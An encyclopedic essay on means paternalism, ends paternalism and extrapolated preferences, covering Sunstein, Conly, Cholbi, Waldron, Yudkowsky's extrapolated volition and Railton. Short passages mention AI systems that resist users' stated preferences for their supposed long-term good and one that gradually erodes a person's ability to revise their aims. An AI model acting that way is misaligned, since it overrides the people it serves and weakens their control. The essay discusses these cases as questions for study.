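# Means Paternalism, Ends Paternalism and Extrapolated Preferences

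## What means paternalism, ends paternalism and extrapolation are

Paternalism is steering or overriding a person's choice for their own good, in the belief that the choice is unlikely to serve it. A state acts paternalistically when it makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety, and so does a husband when he hides sleeping pills from his depressed wife. Philosophers, economists and legal scholars distinguish means paternalism, which accepts a person's aim but corrects how they pursue it, from ends paternalism, which replaces or overrides the aim itself. Many writers find ends paternalism far more objectionable.

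Preference extrapolation complicates the division between means and ends paternalism. To extrapolate someone's preferences is to work out what they would want if they had, say, more knowledge, more time to think or a better character. Anyone who acts on the result can claim to serve the person's own wishes, even if the person doesn't currently want it.

### Defining paternalism

The standard definition of paternalism comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who gives a version of it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. On his account, X acts paternalistically toward Y if X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, does so without Y's consent, and does so only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

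Nudges fit this definition badly. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice, such as a reminder, a warning or a default setting, that changes what people tend to do without closing any option. Cass Sunstein's *The Storrs Lectures* (2013) therefore uses a wider definition, under which a government is paternalistic when it doubts that people's choices will promote their welfare and takes steps to influence or alter those choices for their own good. Julian Le Grand's *Future Imperfect* (2018) restates a similar definition from his book with Bill New. They call an intervention paternalistic if the government intends it to address an individual's failure of judgment and to further that individual's own good.

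Both definitions include an element of distrust. *Paternalism Revisited* (Engelen, 2018), a review of books by Sunstein and by Le Grand and New, explains why they need it. If a definition drops the conditions about interference and consent and keeps only the wish to do someone good, paternalism is the same as beneficence. The wider sense is the useful one for extrapolation, because one person can act on another's extrapolated wish without force, and sometimes without the other noticing.

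Protecting third parties, as a law against assault does, is not paternalistic. Many laws have both paternalistic and non-paternalistic justifications. Fuel economy rules, for example, reduce air pollution, which harms everyone, and also save drivers money. Only the concern for drivers' own money makes these rules paternalistic.

### Means and ends

Le Grand notes that his definition leaves open who decides what a person's good consists in. A means paternalist leaves that decision to the person, while an ends paternalist makes it for them.

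Sunstein, who calls the distinction "important but troubled", explains it with a GPS. The driver picks the destination and the device recommends a route, which the driver can ignore at some risk of not getting there. Sunstein's policy example is buying a car. A buyer wants a sensible balance between the purchase price and later fuel costs, but those costs are years away and the buyer does not think of them in the showroom. A means paternalist takes steps to bring them to the buyer's attention.

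Sunstein illustrates ends paternalism with an imagined official who thinks a long life matters most. The official steers people toward longevity even when they have chosen to run certain risks for reasons they believe to be good and sufficient. Sunstein's popular essay *Why Paternalism Is Your Friend* adds chastity as another aim that such an official might press on people. The people in these examples need not be misinformed, since they may know the odds and still prefer the risk.

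Whether a means paternalist may restrain someone can depend on the beliefs behind the act, as two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. One man tries to jump from a window because he believes that he will float gently to the ground. He is mistaken about the facts, so a means paternalist may restrain him. Another man tries to jump because he believes that it is important to be spontaneous. If he is mistaken at all, it is about values, so only an ends paternalist may restrain him.

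### Soft and hard

How forcefully a paternalist acts is separate from what the paternalist corrects. Sunstein ranks interventions from soft to hard by how much they cost the chooser. A soft intervention leaves the choice open and easy to make, while a hard one forbids it or makes it expensive. He prefers to treat this as a continuum, and he counts psychological costs, such as distress from a graphic warning, along with fines. He suggests that writers who want a sharp line draw it at material costs.

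Either aim can go with either kind of tool. Sunstein offers one example of each combination:

| | Means paternalism | Ends paternalism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft paternalism | Fuel-economy labels on cars | Automatic enrollment in a particular political party |
| Hard paternalism | Fuel-economy standards that carmakers must meet | A criminal ban on same-sex relations |

The fuel-economy standard is hard paternalism because it takes cars off the market that people would have bought. It is still means paternalism if officials impose it because buyers want to spend less over the life of a car and keep failing to. Sunstein has in mind US rules that required carmakers to raise their fleet average above 50 miles per gallon by 2025. Most of the rules' expected benefit was fuel savings for the drivers themselves, even though drivers could already buy such efficient cars and many did not.

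He compares such a mandate to a GPS that forces the car along the best route. He has some reservations about the idea, because some drivers enjoy the scenery or feel nostalgic about the longer road. An ordinary GPS does these drivers little harm, since they can leave the route where they like, but the coercive one holds them to somebody else's guess about what they wanted from the trip. So how coercive a measure is does not determine whether it concerns means or ends, but a more coercive measure does more harm when it gets a person's ends wrong.

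Party enrollment is the opposite case. An official who enrolls every citizen in one party, with a simple form for leaving, forces nobody to do anything, but he still replaces their political aim with his own.

The vocabulary varies from author to author. Dworkin calls means paternalism "weak" and ends paternalism "strong". He also uses "soft" and "hard", but unlike Sunstein, he uses them to distinguish cases by whether the person is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) traces that usage to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, and Engelen reports that most philosophers follow it, while most economists draw the distinction by cost. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, an article on the definition of hard paternalism, treats "weak" as a synonym for "soft" in Feinberg's sense. "Weak paternalism" can therefore mean correcting someone's means in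 one article and restraining someone's involuntary conduct in another.

John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge shows how the meanings overlap and differ. Suppose nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist in Dworkin's sense would hold him back by force, find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him go if he does and still wants to cross. By Sunstein's measure, even brief physical force is toward the hard end. Stopping the man corrects his means if he wants to reach the other side safely, but overrides his end if he wants to die.

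Le Grand and New keep these questions apart by treating means and ends as a separate distinction and using "soft" and "hard" only for voluntariness. The simplest consistent usage is to adopt their "means" and "ends" for what the paternalist corrects, use "soft" and "hard" in Sunstein's sense for the cost to the chooser, and call choices voluntary or involuntary where Feinberg's question comes up.

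### Extrapolation

Anyone who says that a person has chosen the wrong means needs a standard for the right ones. Le Grand asks, "But failure as compared to what?" Many behavioral economists answer by describing a hypothetical choice. Le Grand quotes Sunstein and his co-author, the economist Richard Thaler, who look to what people would endorse with "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of will-power". Thaler and Sunstein also have a shorter test, which Sunstein repeats in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Taken together, the two standards rely on the judgment of an idealized version of the person making the choice.

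This step from an actual person to an altered one is extrapolation. It involves changing something about a person and working out what the altered person wants. The actual person is the current self, and the altered one is the idealized self. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue the right goals, gives an example. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade, and you bring that because you imagine your friend would ask for it if he knew what you now know. You have changed one belief in your model of him and left everything else as it was.

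The best-known formula for extrapolation comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). He proposed giving an extremely powerful AI the goal of acting on what humankind would want, so far as people's wishes agree once the AI has extrapolated them. He describes this as what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster", had "grown up farther together" and were "more the people we wished we were". He calls a person's actual choice a "decision" and the result of extrapolation a "volition".

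The proposal thus concerned everyone's wishes combined, but much of the difficulty arises even with one person. Yudkowsky explains his terms with an imagined man called Fred, who in one example asks for the wrong one of two boxes. It is hard to say whether acting on an altered Fred's wish helps Fred.

A great deal turns on what the procedure changes. There are five main candidates, which run roughly from the least disturbing to the most:

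1. Factual beliefs. The friend learns what is in the refrigerator. Facts about oneself belong here too. The Alignment Forum entry imagines someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, sincerely believes that he acts from the goodness of his heart, and changes his mind on seeing a printout of his emotions that is full of bitterness toward people who wear them.
2. Quality of reasoning. The person thinks for longer, thinks better or hears more arguments. Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and who after another week of thought would prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear. Arguments can also reach further than that: a person bent on revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations.
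3. Self-control. The person does what he or she already means to do. Engelen describes someone who wants a job and is too lazy to get out of bed for the interview.
4. Character. The person becomes less resentful, say, or kinder. Yudkowsky has Fred decide to kill a man named Steve, on the ground that Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind reveals that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalization. It also reveals that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred in him would be horrified at the plan.
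5. Basic values. The person comes to care about different things for their own sake. A motorcyclist who prizes the wind in his hair above safety becomes one who prizes safety.

Yudkowsky's formula covers the first four fairly directly. "Knew more" changes beliefs, and "thought faster", which he stretches to include thinking smarter, changes reasoning. Becoming more the people we wished we were covers both self-control and character, and growing up together adds the influence of other people. No clause directly changes anyone's basic values, but they can change as a result of the others, because a person who has learned enough, argued enough and lost enough hatred may end up caring about different things.

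Directly replacing a person's values is different from extrapolating them. According to the Alignment Forum entry, a pill that made you want to kill people would not make killing right; it would only make you want to do something other than what is right. The entry also excludes arguments that work by "hacking" the brain. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with a joke about a process that is labelled as extrapolating Fred's volition but imagines him replaced with a potted plant and decodes its waving leaves. Some changes produce a new wish that can't be counted as Fred's, and a theory of extrapolation has to specify which ones.

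A related problem is that preferences can be endogenous, meaning that they partly result from the choice or intervention they are used to judge. Sunstein mentions graphic warnings designed to change what people want without necessarily changing what they believe. If such warnings make a smoker loathe cigarettes, and he then approves of the warnings, his approval is weak evidence that they served the ends he had before. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a slower version of the problem, in which an AI system carries out a person's stated objective while gradually reducing the person's ability to revise it.

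Extrapolating for one person at a time is now a practical proposal as well as a philosophical thought experiment. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World*, defends Choice Engines, AI systems that recommend what a consumer would choose if informed and free of bias. In effect, this idealized consumer differs from the real one only in beliefs, reasoning and self-control. Sunstein expects such systems to preserve autonomy while sparing people harm they would otherwise do to their future selves, though he warns in *Liberal AI* that self-interested actors might use them to exploit the same biases. *Positive Alignment* (2026) considers a more ambitious AI, one that resists a user's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and asks when that would be acceptable.

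Yudkowsky defines the distance of an extrapolation as roughly how hard it would be to explain the new wish to the current self. At short distance, the current self would readily agree once the wish was explained. At medium distance, agreement would take extended education and argument, and at long distance the current self would find the wish incomprehensible. Distance does not correspond neatly to the five changes. A hunter-gatherer might need years of teaching before he could say how to program an AI, though much of what he lacked would be ordinary knowledge and skill. Losing one's hatred is a change of character, but Yudkowsky suspects that people would regard it as a short step if they routinely modified their own minds.

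In *Internal and External Paternalism*, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe uses two patients to show why extrapolation is hard to classify. One is a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood products. A physician gives them to him anyway, because their society regards his religious beliefs as mistaken. The other, Mr. R., was paralyzed from the neck down by a fall while riding. A few days later, after his doctors have explained his prognosis, he asks to be taken off his ventilator. He has full capacity to decide. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. Ben-Moshe supposes that he might also insist that he most values seeing his son get married next year. An intern wants to refuse the request, arguing that Mr. R. is not himself.

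Both interventions go against what the patient now values, so both seem to be ends paternalism. But the intern appeals to Mr. R.'s own values, as a truer or more coherent Mr. R. would hold them, rather than to an outside standard, and means paternalism is supposed to be easier to justify because it respects a person's own values. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, similarly describes Yudkowsky's proposal as "volitional all the way down", meaning that the standard of correctness is still what people would want.

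Telling a friend about the lemonade is as innocent as a GPS giving directions. Giving the motorcyclist a love of safety looks much more like what the official who prizes longevity does, except that the official can now claim the support of the motorcyclist's idealized self. At which of the five changes, if any, does help with means become a change of ends?

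## Why correcting means is thought less objectionable than overriding ends

Whether acting on a person's extrapolated preferences counts as means or ends paternalism matters only if correcting their means is easier to justify than overriding their ends. Defenders of this distinction appeal to authority, knowledge and welfare. They argue that people are entitled to set their own ends, and that outsiders may know more than they do about how to achieve those ends but seldom know more about what matters to them. They also argue that a life goes well or badly by the standard of the person living it, so help that ignores that standard does little to benefit them.

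In ordinary cases these arguments support the same conclusion, and writers often treat them as one, but they support different conclusions in stranger cases. Suppose an adviser knew a motorcyclist so well that she could predict which life would leave him most satisfied in old age. The knowledge argument would no longer count against her overriding his ends, but the authority argument still would. The welfare argument would count against it only if satisfaction in old age is her standard and not his.

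### Authority

The economist B. Douglas Bernheim holds that his views about his own life are paramount because "it is, after all, *my* life". Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, calls this a Kantian idea, meaning that people deserve respect as choosers even when they choose badly. The argument applies even if the person has no special knowledge and doesn't end up better off.

By itself, the argument that my life is my own counts against means paternalism too, because my choice of means is also part of my life, and an official who blocks a foolish choice of means interferes with it. In his Storrs Lectures, Sunstein distinguishes a "thin" concern for autonomy, on which losing a choice is one harm to a person's welfare among others, from a "thick" one, on which freedom of choice is an end in itself. People who hold the thick view tend to object to means paternalism as well. To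 explain why ends paternalism is worse, they need the further premise that people have more authority over their ends than over their means.

One argument for that premise is that people are glad to hand over many choices of means. Hardly anyone wants to decide how to clean tap water or what safety equipment a train should carry. Sunstein argues that people who had to make all such decisions would be less autonomous, because they would have no time left for their own concerns. It is much harder to imagine someone being relieved that an official had picked their religion or career.

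### Knowledge

Mill's main argument against paternalism was that ordinary people know immeasurably more about their own well-being than anyone else can. Society has only general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for the case at hand. Friedrich Hayek made outsiders' ignorance the chief basis of his argument for liberty.

Behavioral research has weakened this argument, but mostly as it applies to means. Reviewing Sarah Conly's book *Against Autonomy* for The New York Review of Books in 2013, Sunstein cites a study in which over 80 percent of drivers thought themselves safer and more skillful than the median driver. Some smokers believe they are less likely to get lung cancer or heart disease than the average nonsmoker. An outsider who has seen the accident or cancer rates knows these risks better than they do. But the rates don't show that they are wrong to enjoy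 speed or cigarettes.

Bernheim builds a principle on this asymmetry. He calls a judgment direct if it concerns outcomes someone cares about for their own sake, and indirect if it concerns what will lead to those outcomes. His example is Norma, who prefers apples to pears but picks a box that turns out to hold a pear. Her indirect judgment was mistaken, and a warning or label might have helped. Economists have found plenty of mistakes like Norma's, but Bernheim denies that they have any evidence of poor direct judgment, such as people liking certain things too much. An analyst who objects to a direct judgment merely has a different opinion about what makes a good life.

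Le Grand and New reach a similar conclusion about government. According to Engelen, they trace failures of reasoning to limited technical ability (people misjudge probabilities, for example) and to limited imagination, willpower and objectivity. Researchers can test for such failures against an objective standard such as logic, but they have no comparable test for whether someone has the right ends. Le Grand and New therefore let a government substitute its judgment for a person's only where that person's means have failed and the government could do better.

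This argument requires outsiders to know people's ends, since otherwise they could not tell that the means had failed. It also depends on how one interprets the lack of evidence that people are mistaken about their ends, which could mean that nobody can be mistaken about them, or that people sometimes are and nobody knows how to detect it. Le Grand and New need only the second, weaker claim, but it leaves their position open to revision if somebody finds a way to study ends.

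The argument also gives less support to means paternalism than it may seem to, because officials can be wrong about means too. They have their own biases and face lobbying from interest groups. On the other side, Sunstein points out that people may know better than anyone how they feel now, but to choose well they must predict how they will feel, and they often get this wrong. For example, some people move to California expecting to be happier there and may be no happier.

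### Welfare

Sunstein defines welfare as whatever choosers think would make their lives go well, which may include pleasure, fidelity to God's will, helping strangers, or a meaningful life with less comfort. On this definition, successfully correcting a person's means makes them better off, whereas overriding their ends can do so only by luck. Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test rests on the same idea.

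Forceful interventions can pass this test too. Sunstein cites research finding that cigarette taxes appear to make smokers happier, apparently because they smoke less or quit. This result would be very odd if people's choices always served their welfare. But it is weaker evidence about smokers' own ends, because the researchers chose happiness as the measure. If a smoker would rather smoke than be slightly happier, the tax has not made him better off by his own standard.

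The welfare argument assumes a theory of welfare that, as Sunstein admits, many people reject. Someone who thinks a life goes well only if it is pure, or obedient to God's commands, will see nothing wrong with steering others toward purity or obedience. The objection that ends paternalism makes people worse off by their own standards will not persuade him, because he thinks those standards need correcting.

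### Coercion in the service of people's own ends

Conly, a philosopher, takes the distinction between means and ends furthest, arguing that a government may force people if it serves their own ends. According to Sunstein's review in The New York Review of Books, she starts by observing that people are too fat, owe too much and save too little. She thinks Mill failed to separate knowing what one wants from knowing how to get it. Most people want long and healthy lives, but many of them eat in ways that make this unlikely. She favors bans where nudges are too weak to help.

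She sets four conditions. The activity must conflict with people's long-term ends as they judge them, so a government may not interfere with someone who really loves collecting license plates. The measure must work, unlike Prohibition. Its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including the frustration of people who lose a choice. Finally, it must do better than the alternatives, so if an education campaign would achieve as much with fewer drawbacks, the government should run the campaign instead.

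Conly thinks that New York's ban on trans fats meets these conditions, and that rules reducing portion sizes can. She is less sure about stopping people from buying soda with food stamps, because she doubts that the gain in health would be large and knows that people enjoy soda. She would ban cigarettes, whereas Le Grand and New propose the milder measure of making smokers buy a permit every year. They too accept that a government may trade some autonomy for well-being.

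Conly has two replies to the complaint that such laws violate autonomy. She argues that autonomy isn't valuable enough to make up for what people lose by choosing badly, and that the laws don't take much of it away. She does not want to work out safety standards for her own car, and she would be grateful to a government that looked into trans fats and took them out of her food. She rejects perfectionism, the view that the state should make people live the lives it considers best, and would not let the state ban sexual practices as sinful.

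Sunstein accepts that no government can follow Mill's principle entirely, but he fears that officials acting on Conly's view would misjudge what people want. Somebody who keeps putting off a diet may be failing to pursue their end, or may care more about good meals than about their weight. If a nudge rests on the wrong guess, people can ignore it, but a ban doesn't give them that option.

The cigarette ban is the hardest of Conly's proposals to justify under her own conditions. It might work as she intends for smokers who want to quit, but it overrides the end of those who know the risks and prefer to smoke. She also cites the public cost of treating lung cancer, which may be a good reason for a ban but is not a paternalistic one. Her position depends heavily on the official's account of people's ends, because once that account is in place and the drawbacks of intervening look acceptable,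 she has no further objection to force.

### Whether correcting means already wrongs a person

Some philosophers doubt that means paternalism is unobjectionable even when the official is right about people's ends. Seana Shiffrin, quoted in Cholbi's *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016), describes paternalists as trying to "take over or control" another person's agency. Shiffrin and Cholbi both hold that a paternalist puts her own judgment in place of someone else's because she thinks hers is better, whether the judgment is about ends or means. She can do this without force, for example by withholding information or bribing someone to do something sensible.

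Cholbi nevertheless thinks that correcting means is usually the mildest form of the wrong. He divides practical reasoning into three powers. *Recognition* is seeing an end as worth considering at all, *discrimination* is weighing such ends and choosing among them, and *satisfaction* is carrying out the choice. His example is a recovered alcoholic who wants to keep her grown son from drinking, and who might deceive him in any of three ways:

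- She interferes with his recognition if she hides alcohol and its appeal from him altogether, by choosing restaurants that don't serve it, changing the channel during advertisements and driving away friends who drink.
- She interferes with his discrimination if she exaggerates the dangers of alcohol so that he decides against it.
- She interferes with his satisfaction if he has already decided to abstain and she conceals an invitation from a friend who drinks heavily.

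Every version involves deception, so comparing them isolates what is wrong with the paternalism itself. Cholbi thinks concealing the invitation is the least bad, for two reasons. First, it intrudes least on who the son is, because once he has decided to abstain, he faces much the same practical problem as anyone else with that aim. Exaggerating the dangers changes the aim itself, and with it what would count as carrying out his plans. Second, concealing the invitation shows the least mistrust, since the mother accepts his decision about drinking and doubts only whether he will stick to it.

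The authority argument was missing the premise that choosing ends does more than choosing means to make someone a particular person, so interference with ends takes more away. This ranking only compares interferences with the same end, and a person may reasonably mind being kept from his church far more than being kept from his favorite brand of pasta. Other wrongs can also reverse the ranking. Tying a man to a chair to keep him from a dessert interferes only with satisfaction, yet Cholbi allows that it may be worse overall than lying to him about how the dessert tastes. This is a problem for Conly, because coercion can be seriously wrong even when it serves the right end.

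Conly answers the charge of disrespect by arguing that if people do reason badly about means, it is no insult to judge their abilities accurately and respond accordingly. Cholbi replies that anyone who respects a fallible power must respect it even when it fails. He compares this with a judge's duty to set aside hearsay even when it is informative. Below some minimum of competence, this deference no longer applies, and the task becomes protecting or restoring the person's agency.

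Cholbi holds that paternalism is presumptively wrong but that a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong, so his reply leaves some corrections permissible. He and Conly disagree about what counts against paternalism. Conly counts the frustration people feel when someone overrules them, while Cholbi counts a wrong that remains even if the son never learns of the invitation and so never feels frustrated.

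The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reviewing Sunstein in The New York Review of Books in 2014, raises a different objection, that nudges bypass a person's reasoning. Automatic enrollment in a pension works because the same inertia that kept employees from joining keeps them from leaving. They save more, but they are no better at thinking about retirement. Waldron sees an affront to dignity in the fact that "my choosing is being made a mere means to my ends by somebody else". This objection applies even when the nudge serves the person's own ends.

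His example is drunk driving. Americans reported driving drunk about 112 million times a year, and crashes involving alcohol killed 10,228 people in 2010. Lawmakers prefer to say that alcohol is responsible for 31 percent of traffic deaths. All of these figures are true, and the 31 percent figure is better at keeping people from driving drunk, but a driver can learn almost nothing from it about how dangerous a particular trip would be.

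Sunstein has suggested, while calling the idea possibly reckless, that concern for autonomy may be only a rule of thumb for promoting welfare. Waldron objects that autonomy is a principle about how people pursue their preferences, not just another preference. Sunstein has a better reply when he asks what is demeaning about a pension plan that employees can leave whenever they like, since there has to be some default. Waldron concedes much of this. He finds Sunstein's nudges sensible individually and thinks that openness about them might reduce the affront, but he is troubled by a world in which other people have arranged nearly every choice he makes.

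He objects to a method, so a means paternalist can avoid the objection by giving people accurate information and arguments and letting them decide. Cholbi agrees that honest persuasion is usually not paternalistic. He makes an exception for someone who piles up reasons while pressing for a quick answer, since that gives the other person no chance to think.

### Whether overriding ends is ever right

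Other critics of the distinction think it protects ends too much. In 2013, Sunstein wanted governments to avoid ends paternalism, whether soft or hard. By 2020 he was more guarded, proposing a "working presumption" that outsiders should treat each person as the best judge of his or her own well-being, so far as the person is adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. He worded this to avoid claiming that people *are* the best judges, and he held that considerations of welfare can rebut the presumption even for someone's ends.

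Sunstein argues for this partly by criticizing Bernheim. Some lives go badly on any reasonable account because they are painful, brutal or short. An analyst who objects to ends that lead to such a life is doing more than voicing a different opinion. The reasons for deferring to preferences that people formed by adapting to injustice or severe deprivation are also weak. And the claim that informed choosers always know best is itself a disputed position in the philosophy of welfare.

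He finds fault with each of the main theories. Satisfying people's preferences can leave them worse off when they are ignorant or biased. Making people feel good isn't enough either. He imagines a tennis player who does not much enjoy tennis but wants to find out how good she can get, and she is making no mistake. Lists of objective goods tend to underrate how much people differ. He offers the presumption as something people could accept in practice even if they disagree about these theories.

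The exception is narrow because Sunstein thinks a very wide range of lives are good, or at least not bad, and wants officials to hesitate before declaring that a life falls outside that range. Someone who accepts some loss of health and longevity for an exciting life is probably safe from interference.

Sunstein suggests that people who choose objectively terrible lives are almost certainly misinformed or biased, perhaps in a way that nobody can identify, though he allows that they may not be. If officials may infer a hidden bias from the badness of an end, they can present any override as a correction of means. A fairer rule would require separate evidence of a mistake. Without it, officials would have to admit that they were overriding an end and justify doing so.

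Bernheim would answer that an outsider has no objective ground for ranking the ends of an informed person. Le Grand and New would ask for evidence that the ends are wrong and would not expect to find any. Acland (2018) disagrees, arguing that their framework is flawed because it restricts justifiable paternalism to means. Engelen proposes a middle course, in which outsiders criticize someone's goals by appeal to that person's more fundamental goals. He notes that even most macho drivers don't want to die in a crash. His proposal doesn't need an objective standard, but it gives outsiders no way to criticize the goals of the person in Sunstein's hardest case, who wants a terrible life more deeply than anything else.

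Few of these writers forbid overriding ends altogether, so the best-supported version of the difference is that overriding someone's ends needs a stronger justification than correcting their means. Cholbi allows that a benefit could be large enough to justify interfering with ends, though it would have to be larger than the benefit needed to justify correcting means. Sunstein observes that even defenders of the thick view of autonomy tend to make exceptions for compelling reasons.

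### What extrapolation would gain by counting as means paternalism

If extrapolation counts as means paternalism, anyone who acts on an extrapolated wish has a lighter burden of justification. Sunstein's presumption would help them even more directly, because it calls for deference to informed and unbiased choices, and extrapolation tries to work out what those would be. The extrapolated wish would then receive the deference that the person's actual, uninformed choice had lost. Conly's argument might even allow an official to enforce that wish. The intern who wants to keep Mr. R. on his ventilator could claim to be serving Mr. R.'s own ends despite his present refusal.

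But the arguments for the difference do not transfer so easily to extrapolated preferences. The authority argument protects ends that a person has set. If the extrapolation changed only his belief about what is in the refrigerator, those ends are intact, but if it changed his character, the idealized self may have set different ones. The knowledge argument transfers even less well, because Mill and Bernheim relied on people's special access to their own experience, and nobody has experience of being his own idealized self. A model of that self therefore lacks the authority of firsthand knowledge. The welfare argument appeals to success by the person's own standard, but this could mean the standard of his actual or idealized self, and the two may disagree.

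Some objections would remain even if everyone agreed to call extrapolation means paternalism. The extrapolator might get the answer wrong. Even an accurate extrapolation substitutes one person's reasoning for another's, and this substitution is not always mild, even when only factual beliefs are changed. Suppose the mother in Cholbi's example knew a true fact about alcohol that would lead her son to give it up, and she hid the bottles instead of telling him. She would be weighing the reasons for him, which by Cholbi's ranking is worse than helping him keep a decision he has already made. The friend who brings lemonade is less open to this objection, because the person who asked for juice had already decided to have a drink.

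Waldron's complaint would also apply. People who were given whatever their idealized selves would choose might get better results for life without becoming better at choosing.

Consent would largely meet both objections. Cholbi holds that it removes the paternalism, as when psychiatric patients agree in advance to treatment that they may later resist. An extrapolator could also tell the person her conclusions and reasons and let him decide, which would make her an adviser. This is feasible at what Yudkowsky calls short distance, but not at long distance, where the person could not follow her explanation. He might have agreed beforehand to let someone extrapolate his wishes, but he could not give informed consent to the particular wish that resulted.

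## The view that extrapolation only corrects means

Extrapolation looks most like means paternalism when someone has asked for the wrong thing because of a simple factual mistake. On the view that extrapolation only corrects means, every case is fundamentally like this. The idealized self has the same ends as the current self and just knows better how to reach them, so acting on the extrapolated wish is no more an imposition than giving a driver directions.

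### Fred and the boxes

Yudkowsky introduces extrapolation with a case that fits this view very well. There are two boxes, A and B, and exactly one of them contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The person he asks wants to help him and knows that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks that handing over box A would not really help Fred, and he offers four ways of stating the problem:

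1. Fred would be disappointed on opening box A, and happier on opening box B.
2. If Fred takes box A, he will predictably look back and wish he had taken box B. If he takes box B, he will be satisfied with his choice.
3. Fred wanted the box containing the diamond, and he chose box A only because he guessed that it was the one.
4. If Fred had known which box contained the diamond, he would have chosen box B.

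All four statements favor box B for Fred, but they are different tests, and small changes to the story can make their results differ. Suppose box A contains a glass imitation and Fred never finds out. Nothing is wrong by the first two tests, since he feels no disappointment or regret, but he still lacks the diamond he wanted. The first two tests can also differ from each other. A gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds is disappointed, but may not regret betting because he still thinks it was the right choice.

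The regret test sometimes gives no answer. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wouldn't want a banana tomorrow if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't. He calls this kind of self-contradiction "muddle".

The third test depends on what Fred's actual request was for, and the fourth on what a better-informed Fred would choose. Suppose Fred loves guessing games and wants to win the diamond by guessing. If he already knew the diamond was in box B, he would have nothing to guess and would just take that box. So the helper should give him box B under the fourth test, but under the third, that would spoil the guessing game he wanted.

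Only the third test guarantees that the helper doesn't interfere with Fred's end. Extrapolation relies on the fourth, which doesn't specify how the new information changes his choice. If Fred learned that thieves had taken the diamond from his neighbor, he might not want it at all. A defender of the means view could reply that Fred only ever wanted a diamond he could honestly keep. That is plausible, but it is a further claim about Fred's ends, which the fourth test doesn't establish.

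### Wanting "box A" and wanting "the box with the diamond"

Fred wants box A because he wants the diamond and believes that box A contains it. Once he learns that the diamond is in box B, he has no reason to want box A, but he wants the diamond as much as before. Both "Fred wants box A" and "Fred wants box B" are correct, the first as a description of his request and the second as a description of what would satisfy the desire behind it. As Yudkowsky points out, the informed Fred is so close to the real one that people say Fred wants box B without noticing that they have imagined an informed Fred.

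The same request could express a different desire. If Fred's grandfather had carved box A and Fred wanted it as a keepsake, learning about the diamond would make no difference to him, and a helper who gave him box B would override his end. The simplest way to find out which desire Fred has is to tell him where the diamond is and see which box he asks for.

Even a helper who is sure that only the means are at fault can correct them in many ways. Yudkowsky's list includes advising Fred to ask for box B, letting him look inside, handing him box B, destroying box A with a flamethrower, and quietly moving the diamond into box A. The helper could also let Fred make the mistake so that he learns to choose more carefully. All of these respect Fred's wish for a diamond, but they treat him differently. Advising him is hardly paternalistic, whereas destroying box A takes the decision away from him.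 Moving the diamond gives him both the box he requested and what he wanted from it, though he never learns that he guessed wrong.

Yudkowsky also describes a more stubborn Fred, who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong. This Fred would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls his volition muddled, because Fred wants the diamond but also seems to want people to do as he says without arguing. If Fred wants obedience only as a way to get the diamond, giving him box B corrects just his means. If he values obedience for its own sake, the helper has to choose between two of his ends.

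### From better information to better reasoning

The friend who asks for orange juice and gets lemonade also appears in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. As in Fred's case, the helper imagines the friend with one more piece of information and acts on what that friend would say. But we are told what Fred wants, while the helper here has to guess what the friend wants. Lemonade is a good substitute if the friend wants something cold and sweet, and a bad one if he needs orange juice for a recipe. So even this correction depends on an assumption about the friend's ends. The assumption is safe because it is probably right and the friend can turn down the lemonade.

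Yudkowsky's phrase "thought faster" extends the idea from information to reasoning. His man with the elaborate system of ropes and sticks for retrieving a banana may already know everything he needs to work out the method with three ropes and a teddy bear, given another week's thought. He wants the banana just as much under either plan, so improving the plan is as clearly a matter of means as telling Fred where the diamond is. The exception would be a man who enjoys rigging up ropes, because the simpler method would remove much of his reason for the project.

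But not all reasoning is about plans. Arbital divides extrapolation for one person into three directions: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-understanding with some added self-control. The arguments include moral ones. In Arbital's example, a long talk persuades someone to give up revenge on the Capulet family.

Whether the talk corrects his means depends on why he wanted revenge. If he hoped to make his own family safer, he may learn that feuds have the opposite effect, and then he is like the man with the ropes. If he wanted the Capulets to suffer because he thought they deserved it, the long-run effects of feuding don't show that his plan would fail, but they give him something else to care about. The same conversation can therefore correct a man's means or change his ends, and "thought faster" covers both cases.

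### Railton's ideal adviser

Arbital lists the philosopher Peter Railton's work among the closest academic forerunners of extrapolated volition. His 1986 essay "Moral Realism", reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton 2003), offers a theory of what is good for a person, as opposed to morally good. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and flawless reasoning about means. He calls the result A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's position. Roughly, the answer is what is good for A.

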